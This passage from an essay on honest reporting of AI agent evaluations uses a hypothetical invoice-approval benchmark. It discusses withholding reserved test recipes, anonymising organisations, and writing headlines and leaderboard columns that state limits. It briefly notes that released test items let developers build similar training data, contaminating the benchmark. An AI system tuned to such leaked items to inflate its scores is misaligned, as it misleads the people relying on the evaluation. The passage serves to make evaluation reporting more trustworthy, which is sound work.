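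The builder can publish the public recipes and keep the reserved ones private. Hiding the public recipes achieves little, since developers can freely study the public tasks. Publishing them lets outsiders look for faults like the one the probe revealed in the altered copies.

The builder could publish only the number of tasks, the probe's score and an untuned agent's score for the reserved recipe. An independent tester could inspect the recipe in confidence, and the builder could publish it in full when a new one replaces it. AAIMES Network argues that contamination falls substantially only when a large proportion of a test set is withheld, because developers can use released items to generate similar training data. By that standard, holding out 100 of the 400 invoice tasks is probably not enough.

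A company may not want rivals to learn how it approves payments, or that an AI agent gets 61% of its invoices wrong. The builder can use letters instead of names and describe each organisation by its size, accounting software and general approval rules. If there are only four companies and their industry is small, even these descriptions may identify them. The builder could then publish only the number of organisations, the average score and the standard deviation (4, 55% and 14.3 points for the untuned agent). Readers can use these to calculate the uncertainty in the average and the range for a new organisation. They can't see which kind of organisation the agent does worst on, so an outside reviewer with access to the full results should look for such patterns.

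AAIMES Network similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. It also asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, which matters more when outsiders can't check the data.

The remaining objection is that hardly anyone reads long caveats. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms and checklists duplicate work and have had little uptake. Their own system fills in most fields automatically and offers separate views for researchers and policy readers. A builder can do something similar by putting the main limits in the headline, the complete statement beside the score, and the checklist and technical details in an appendix. An honest headline need not be much longer than the misleading one:

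> Our agent passed 75% of invoice tasks with familiar decoys and 57% with new ones, in a test covering four organisations.

Leaderboards have even less space, but they could add two columns, one for the number of organisations and one for the lowest and highest scores among them. The agent tested on organisations left out of its tuning would be listed with 4 organisations and scores from 45% to 74%.
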